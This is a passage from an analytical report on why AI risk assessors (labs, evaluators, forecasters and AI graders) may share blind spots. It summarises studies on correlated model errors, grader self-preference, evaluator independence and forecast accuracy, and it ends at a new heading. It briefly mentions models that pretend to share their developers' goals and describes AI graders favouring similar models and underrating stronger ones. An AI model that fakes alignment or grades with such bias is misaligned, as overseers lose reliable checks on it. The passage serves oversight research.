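Thirty-three of the first 57 references (58%) have an asterisk. Most are companies' accounts of their own models, such as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The report begins by explaining what current AI systems are, so it naturally cites the companies that make them there. The proportion is probably lower in the parts about jobs or government policy, so 58% is not an estimate for the whole list.

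The asterisks also miss some industry work. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. The AlphaFold 3 paper, on predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, has none either, although it came mainly from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Even if every industry paper were marked, the asterisks would not show indirect dependence on industry. An evaluator's study of an unreleased model relies on access that the lab granted, and a university study may rely entirely on a lab's published scores, but neither would count as an industry source.

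Some evidence can hardly come from anyone but AI companies, because they can see how customers use their models. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by these companies as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups are using AI in real cyberattacks. The asterisks in the reference list make it easier to avoid double counting this evidence, at least for readers who check the list.

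Industry research is also prominent in AI generally. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), an analysis of about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022, reports that industry-funded papers were more insular in what they cited than other papers and more likely to cite recent work. The influence of industry-funded papers was also growing. The analysis covers all kinds of AI research and ends in 2022, so it is only indirect evidence about the current literature on safety.

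If the companies leave something out, the same gap could pass unnoticed into a document that governments treat as independent. The 2026 edition leaves bias and privacy largely to other bodies, so an official who reads nothing else will also see little of the ethics literature.

### Papers shared on social media

More AI papers come out than anyone can read, so some people rely on others to pick the interesting ones. In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two X accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly post new AI papers to large audiences. Half of the papers the accounts shared were posted within a day of release, and 95% within a week.

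To find out whether the posts made a difference, Weissburg and colleagues paired each shared paper with one that neither account had shared. The two papers had to come from the same year and the same conference or journal, and have similar numbers of authors with similar citation records. Among the candidates, they picked the one whose title and abstract were closest in subject. They found matches for 6,890 of AK's papers and 955 of Komatsuzaki's.

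The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For the papers Komatsuzaki shared, the medians were 31 and 12. Among the 939 pairs with review scores available, conference reviewers had given the shared papers and their matches similar scores, so a difference in quality probably doesn't explain the gap.

AK and Komatsuzaki may be good at spotting papers that people will find exciting, and those papers would collect more citations even if nobody saw the posts. Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for this by using review scores as a stand-in for everything they couldn't match. Before the correction, a shared paper was 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half of the sample. The correction reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. However, reviewers aren't asked to predict excitement, so their scores may be a poor stand-in for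 it.

Randomised trials would answer the question better, because chance would decide which papers get a post. Weissburg and colleagues cite two, from 2016 and 2023, that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. They respond that AI researchers use X more than people in most other fields and that their own study covers accounts with unusually large followings.

An ordinary post probably matters much less. *GitScholar* (2026) includes an analysis of tweets from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers. Nine of the ten most active accounts were bots, which posted about 58% of the tweets. After the researchers removed the 30 most active bots, the number of likes a paper received was only weakly related to its citations a year later.

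AK also posted 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki posted, so someone who followed AK and added Komatsuzaki as a second source would mostly see the same papers again. When many people in the field are discussing a paper, they may all have found it in the same place.

All of this evidence concerns citations by researchers. Neither study covers where officials, evaluators or lab staff get their news about AI, and people who write policy or run tests may never cite a paper. It would be useful to survey staff at each kind of organisation about which sources they used for a recent judgement and which hazards they considered. If people who used the same sources also left out the same hazards, that would connect their reading to their blind spots much more directly than citation counts can.

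### Movement between labs and evaluators

People carry information between organisations when they change jobs. Huo reported widespread questions about outside evaluators' independence and the state of their science. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too closely tied to the leading companies.

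Several such ties are public:

- Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had spent three years at OpenAI. TIME reported that Barnes left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests for AI models.
- An Anthropic employee left for METR in 2026, as Curi reported.
- Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator.
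- Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. He now runs the evaluator Guidelight.

The last two examples come from *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which maps the connections between AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's 12 member organisations had published an open letter calling on frontier companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of the members don't meet that description themselves.

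Personal ties can also connect assessors to the labs they assess. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined only after the investigation was over.

These examples prove that information can travel this way, but not that it usually does. Bak-Coleman describes the map as incomplete and made it largely with AI. The map also doesn't count the evaluators' staff who never worked at a lab or for a related charity, and without that count nobody can tell how unusual the others are. Bak-Coleman dismisses the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a "crank" claim, but this has no bearing on whether the connections exist.

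AI companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small community and that former lab staff are well suited to testing models. Few people outside the labs have the skills to evaluate a frontier model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model pretends to share its developers' goals. A firm that had never employed anyone from the field would be more independent, but it might miss problems that former lab staff would spot quickly.

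People who change jobs can also bring knowledge that outsiders couldn't otherwise get. A former employee may know which tests a lab trusts, what it stopped measuring, and which worries never appeared in a system card. That knowledge is useful even if the person also brings some of the lab's assumptions.

Hiring from a lab can make an outside evaluator more accurate, but also more likely to share the lab's errors. Suppose the lab's estimate of a risk has an error variance of 1, while the evaluator's has an error variance of 2 because it lacks inside knowledge. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a variance of 0.75. The evaluator then hires someone from the lab, which cuts its own error variance to 1 but gives its errors a correlation of *r* with the lab's. The variance of the average becomes (1 + *r*)/2, so the hire improves the combined estimate if *r* is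 below 0.5 and worsens it if *r* is higher.

People who change employers don't necessarily agree with the old one. Barnes told TIME that she had been among the most openly critical people at OpenAI. If critics are more likely than others to leave a lab for an evaluator, the evaluator may share fewer of the lab's errors than its staff's careers suggest. It may then share more errors with other evaluators, because they have hired critics too.

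Evaluators can gain inside knowledge of a lab without taking a job there. In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, whose virology test OpenAI uses. When more labs rely on the same few evaluators, a mistake by one evaluator will affect more labs, even if that evaluator is independent of each of them.

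What evaluators learn can correct other assessors' mistakes only if it reaches them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. METR's team at Anthropic will see far more than its readers do, so how much others benefit from its access depends on how much the published assessment contains.

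People outside this small community sometimes notice different gaps. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations don't measure how often models introduce security flaws into the software they write, or how much their answers vary between prompts. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients and has a commercial interest in finding fault with its competitors, but these omissions are specific enough for others to check.

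### Common funders

Most of the debate about money concerns motives. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires both invest in AI companies and fund charities that set up or support the evaluators. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict of interest would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman thinks people would obviously trust environmental inspectors less if oil companies' investors had paid for them.

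METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, and Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the lab, and that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients, so the fee probably doesn't make it financially dependent on Anthropic.

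Money can also affect what evaluators know, even if nobody tries to influence their findings, because funders choose which projects to support and so which questions get studied. If one charity pays for most of the work on a risk, several organisations may study it in similar ways and leave other risks alone. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which in 2022 made grants to organisations, researchers and media projects concerned with long-term risks. The fund closed after Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, but they think it had already strengthened the community concerned with these risks and widened its influence.

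We can't tell from common funding alone which way any shared error would go. Investors in AI companies gain if people think the products are safe. Charities that exist to prevent an AI catastrophe have more reason to support people who take the danger seriously. An evaluator with links to both could lean either way or neither. To look for an effect of funding, evaluators with charitable, commercial and government funding could assess the same model separately, and someone could then compare the hazards they chose to test for and their results. Evaluators who had all read the same papers might still leave out the same hazards, so the comparison would need some from outside the field.

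## AI models as a shared source

Assessors who share no staff, funders or reading may still use the same AI models. Only a few companies make the most capable models, and assessors who need thousands of answers marked or probabilities estimated can rarely afford to have people do it. If these models share a mistake, it can enter the work of a lab, an evaluator and a government institute at the same time, even if none of them has seen the others' results.

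### Graders, readers and forecasters

The best-documented use is as *AI graders*, which mark other models' answers. A multiple-choice test needs only an answer key, but someone has to read a long answer about a laboratory procedure and decide whether it would work. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, reports that models increasingly do this marking, with mixed reliability and possible systematic biases. RAND, an American research organisation, also uses AI graders in its studies of AI. When it tested several, their average errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points. The best did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts and cost far less.

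OpenAI and Anthropic both use ExploitGym, so an AI judge grades their results too. AISI's tests with Petri depend on AI models even more.

There is less evidence about the use of models to read documents. Yang and Wang (2026) note in *Benchmark Illusion* that researchers use models to extract information from documents and summarise evidence. AI safety researchers do this too: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh and Roytburg and Miller both used models to sort papers. But no lab or institute seems to have published how often its staff rely on a model's summary when they judge a risk.

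Models also stand in for expert forecasters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much AI would help attackers in various scenarios. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a *Delphi study*, in which people give estimates, see anonymous feedback and revise their answers, but only nine accepted. The scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different skills. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

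Other researchers are considering the same approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists simulated experts as an option alongside human specialists and forecasters, because few people know both AI and the relevant field, and consulting them is expensive. But five experts simulated by one model are not independent. If the model is wrong about how hackers work, it will probably be wrong in every role, and a reviewer who looks for implausible values may miss a mistake that sounds plausible.

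### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, and of 349 models to 12,032 harder questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

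Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more of the same mistakes. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Assessors tend to choose the most accurate models, so they may be choosing the ones whose mistakes are most alike.

Models can share mistakes in specialised fields as well. When models failed questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but to benefit from this, an assessor would have to recognise the right answer when only one or two models gave it.

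### What shared mistakes do to grading

A grader without an answer key has to rely on its own idea of the right answer. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Under this method, a model gains a mark when it makes the same mistake as the grader and loses one when it is right and the grader is wrong. Graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. This could be dangerous when a lab tests its strongest model yet, because an older grader may mark down answers that are better than its own.

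Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade 39 others. The models wrote answers to 8,707 questions, and the graders marked each answer right or wrong without a key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which allowed the researchers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader:

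similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if their accuracies stayed the same but their errors were independent. A similarity of 0 means the models agree only as often as chance, and 1 means they always agree.

All nine graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Accuracy explained part of this, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for it, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The study doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, because the researchers couldn't make a model less similar to a grader without also changing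 its abilities.

One might expect a second grader from another company to solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why it may not help much. If two graders each accept a proportion *p* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

proportion of false claims that both accept = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

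Suppose two graders each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both graders, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the figure only to 8.2%, while halving each grader's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models, using simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. An assessor would probably gain more by choosing a more accurate model as the second grader than by choosing one from a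 different developer.

### Three companies' models as forecasters

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, but after Spiro removed 154 questions suspected of this, the average correlation was still 0.78.

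Three models with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number of opinions. Spiro gives a slightly higher figure, 1.3. In either case, averaging the three forecasts would be barely better than using one.

This doesn't show that the models share a blind spot, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes their errors correlated even if the forecasts are independent given the outcome. Suppose half of all events happen. Two forecasters give an average probability of 60% to events that happen and 40% to events that don't, and their probabilities vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. On average, both are then 40 points too low on events that happen and 40 points too high on the rest, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

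These imaginary forecasters are about as correlated as Spiro's models and similarly accurate. But they are conditionally independent, so anyone who combines their forecasts by multiplying odds learns as much from the second as from the first. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Spiro's more direct evidence of a shared error is that every model's average forecast was too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

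Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that November with its first after 1 February 2023. The community had moved towards both the models' forecasts and the truth. After allowing for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found no significant effect from the models (*p* = 0.36).

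That result weakens the worry only a little. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and it covered about three months, when many forecasters may not have started using AI. The Metaculus community was also much more accurate than any of the three models, so it had little reason to defer to them. An official who has to judge an unfamiliar risk within days may have more reason to defer to a model.

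People and models can also share errors without either copying the other. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the community's biases across five subjects already resembled the models' (correlation 0.87). Both overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five subjects are too few to be sure, but if Spiro is right, someone who asks a model for a second opinion may get their own assumptions back.

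The three models in this study are old, but newer ones also produce similar forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, report that the best AI forecasting systems still rely mainly on off-the-shelf language models. On 113 questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 differed more. The researchers then searched for the best combination of five forecasts. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but excluding it lowered the best combination's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. These figures are rough because the researchers chose and scored the combinations on the same questions.

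Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found a similar pattern when combining forecasts from 15 models. The statistical method used gave more weight to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', and hardly favoured the more accurate ones. But on 94 questions whose answers the models couldn't have learned in training, the plain average was less accurate than answering 50% every time, and the weighted combination was only slightly more accurate. Douven told the models not to search the internet, so forecasting systems that can look things up may do better.

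### How much agreement to expect

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement would be normal. Suppose two models each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right. If all questions are equally hard and the models' errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%.

Now suppose that half the questions are easy, and both models always get them right. On the other half, each is right only 40% of the time. Both models are still 70% accurate, and their errors are still independent on any given question, but they agree far more often.

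| | Both right | Both wrong | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equally hard | 49% | 9% | 58% |
| Easy half | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Hard half | 16% | 36% | 52% |
| Easy and hard halves together | 58% | 18% | 76% |

Whether it is striking that two models agree on 76% of questions depends on how often they would agree by chance. Goel and colleagues' formula gives them a similarity of 0.43 if chance agreement is 58%, and zero if it is 76%.

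*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applies this objection to the studies by Kim and Goel and their colleagues. Nikhil Garg worked on both this critique and Kim's study. The critique uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, then predicts how likely each answer is to be correct. Jo and colleagues also gave each answer option its own difficulty, so their baseline allowed for wrong options that everyone finds tempting. They counted only agreement beyond these predictions as excess.

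In an analysis that did not account for question difficulty, the models' errors were strongly correlated, as in the earlier studies. Accounting for difficulty shrank the correlations substantially and made some slightly negative. Much of what looked like models copying each other's mistakes could therefore come from questions that are hard for any model.

Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for AI, so Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the answers of the same models whose agreement they were studying. If every model shares a blind spot, the affected questions will look hard, and the method will treat the shared failure as normal. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, the excess agreement almost disappeared. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can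 account for any pattern of agreement.

Jo and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the HELM models are nearly independent or too alike for the method to detect their dependence. The Hugging Face data are clearer because they include models from a wider range of developers. Differences that overall ability couldn't explain tended to follow a model's developer and family, so some of the excess agreement in those data seems real.

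One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without AI. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair of sentences. Kohli took the majority's answer as correct and used how much people disagreed as a measure of difficulty. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Difficulty for people therefore explained little of the correlation in the models' errors.

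Even when all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be debatable, because people often disagreed about the sentences and the majority's answer isn't always right. A question can also be hard for AI but easy for people, which Kohli's measure wouldn't detect. The study partly answers the objection, but it can't distinguish a weakness that all current models share from a problem that any model would get wrong.

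Shared errors mislead an assessor who consults several AI models, whatever causes those errors, but adding a different model can help only if the current ones are too alike.

### Why models can disagree often and still share errors

Yang and Wang's results seem to suggest the opposite. They compared models' answers on two benchmarks, one with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects and one with 448 expert-level science questions. Models that got more than 60% right still disagreed with each other on 16% to 38% of the questions in the first and 17% to 32% in the second, so two models with similar scores can be right about quite different questions.

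This disagreement is compatible with correlated errors. The two models in the example that agree on 76% of questions disagree on the other 24%, which is well within Yang and Wang's ranges. Under a simple baseline of independent errors and equally hard questions, they would disagree much more often, on 42% of questions, or on about half if each question had ten options. Kim and colleagues also looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while Yang and Wang counted every question, including those that only one model got right.

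Yang and Wang also re-examined a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren. Human graders' marks on the children's essays implied that the programme had an effect of 0.44 on a standardised scale. When eight models marked the essays instead, the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model. Two assessors who used the same model could have agreed on either figure, and they would have needed to try a second model to discover how uncertain it was.

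Yet the effect was smaller in all eight models' marks than in the human graders' marks. If the human marks were right, the models all underestimated the effect, though by different amounts, and comparing them with each other would not have revealed this. They may not have made the same mistake, because inconsistent marking can also make an effect look smaller.

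## Whether forecasters were wrong together

People can compare forecasts about AI with what happened, which they can't do with most judgements of its dangers. The direction of the errors matters as well as their size, because if all the forecasts miss on the same side, their average will too.

Suppose ten people forecast a benchmark score, and each is as likely to be too high as too low. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss on the same side one time in 512. But a single freak result can also put ten well-informed people on the same side, so missing in the same direction on many questions is stronger evidence of a shared blind spot. The questions need to be about different things. A new training method may raise scores in mathematics, science and programming together, and misses in all three may then reflect one misjudgement about the speed of progress.

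### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were specialists in these subjects. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts with others of their own type, and finally debated in mixed groups and forecast again. By the end, they had shared a good deal of information.

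The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the forecasters did on the first 38 questions with known answers. It gives probabilities for four of the AI outcomes, and both groups had considered all four unlikely.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
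| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But if general progress in AI drives all four, the chance could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists. Events that even a very good forecaster considers that unlikely will sometimes happen. The results show that both groups underestimated AI in those years, but they are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias.

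The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore owe as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge of the subject.

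Many individual errors cancelled out. Across the 38 questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast. Individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the institute found no clear evidence that the median forecast beat that rule.

Earlier AI forecasts were not always too low. In 2016, researchers asked 352 AI scientists when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their answers "just right" overall. But the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

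### Forecasts made since 2025

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public to compare their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first three rounds. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored 18 months of predictions by its members and others. He concluded in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

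Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores survey predictions of benchmark results for the end of 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes very rapid progress towards superintelligence.

| Quantity and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 40.7% |
| Cybench score, end of 2025 | 62% (median in Epoch AI's survey) | 82% |
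| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annual revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

The revenue figures are *annualised*, meaning that revenue from a recent month or quarter is scaled up to a full year. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd had expected models to score 97% on it in 2030, and they came close more than three years early. Most of the panel had expected even slower progress than Todd.

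Scoring in October 2026 makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. A year-end forecast proves too low as soon as the actual figure passes it, but nobody can say it is too high until the year is over. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies might still prove too high. Early scoring can't explain the gap on FrontierMath, because the existing score is already almost three times Todd's forecast.

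*AI 2027* underestimated revenue but overestimated the overall pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, estimated that measurable quantities had progressed about 65% as fast in 2025 as in the scenario. They raised this to about 75% after more data came in. The scenario shows the course of events its creators considered the single most likely, but their median forecast was slower.

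### Common sources, caution or surprise

If common sources caused the low forecasts, people with different sources should have made different errors. Members of the public presumably read fewer AI papers than experts do, but they underestimated progress by more. That counts against the idea that a few papers or benchmarks misled everyone. People with the same information can also disagree. Sarma, Bhatt et al. (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that colleagues with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive.

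Panellists do all answer the same questions, however. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a question that offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, with no option to reject all three. This wording distorts the answer of anyone who expects something else, and it could distort many people's answers in the same direction.

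Cautious extrapolation fits the pattern better. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to its earlier pace, and that many of Todd's forecasts therefore fell about halfway between the two. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but if all forecasters do it, even independently, their forecasts will all be too low if the faster trend continues and too high if it doesn't.

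Todd also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. A score that doubles at a steady rate takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise only as a gain of two points will expect the score to go from 10% to 12% in the same time.

The panel's answers about how long a task AI can complete suggest similar caution. METR measures this with a *time horizon*. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies that it would double about every seven months. At that rate, it would pass eight hours around September 2027.

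| | Forecast for end of 2026 | When that pace would reach 8 hours | Median forecast for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | end of 2027 | 2037 |

The experts and the public apparently expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, although the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. They might still be right. But on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This new record already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was only slightly below the other two groups' forecasts.

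Forecasters in the tournament expected too much progress on climate technology, so caution doesn't explain those errors. The forecasters may have given too much weight to how fast each technology was moving at the time, or to announced plans, but the published scores can't show whether they did.

Some of the progress may have been impossible to foresee. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the best-known set of such problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". But with so many people making predictions,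 someone was likely to guess correctly.

It is harder to argue that no one could have foreseen the FrontierMath scores. The median forecast in Epoch AI's survey was nearly exact for the end of 2025, which means many respondents expected rapid progress. But the survey doesn't show that they would have predicted 94% by September 2026. They also underestimated Cybench scores by 20 points, though part of that miss may be due to a flaw in the benchmark, since models can raise their scores by looking up solutions.

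People also change their forecasts together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks named forecasters' dates for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. During 2025, only Todd moved the date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. This could be because they read one another or because they all reacted sensibly to the same events. The forecasting institute's panel moved less uniformly. When the institute repeated a question nine months later about AI's impact by 2040, 15% of respondents had raised their estimate by more than one point on a ten-point scale, and 11% had lowered it by as much.

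### Why company leaders came closer

Company leaders may have been more accurate because they see models before anyone else does and know how much computing power they have ordered and which training methods look promising. They also control part of the outcome, because a leader who predicts faster progress can spend more to achieve it.

AI leaders' predictions are too vague to establish whether they were wrong together. According to Todd, it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever leaders predicted would happen in six months would take between six and 18. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* lists forecasts that are hard to score, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AGI would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term. Elon Musk's prediction in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent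 than any single human by the end of 2025 was clearer, and it was too early.

In an official forecast in March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, quotes the forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* It had to work out a more exact meaning before judging the forecast, and it was sceptical. AI's striking results in mathematics can't show whether it has reached that level in most other disciplines.

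Incentives could also make leaders look well informed. Someone who wants to attract investors or staff has reason to predict rapid progress, and will look accurate whenever progress is rapid. In the tournament, the specialists' optimism made them more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Leaders' predictions also cover only a few years of one technology, so their accuracy could be luck.

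*AI 2027* is another reason to doubt that accurate forecasts required private information. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, and people outside the labs produced it. One of them, Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, so inside knowledge may still have contributed. A fairer test would be to give lab leaders and equally optimistic outsiders the same specific questions, with fixed dates, about each leader's own company and a competitor. If private information explains the leaders' accuracy, they should do better than the outsiders mainly on questions about their own companies.

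### A measure that many forecasts use

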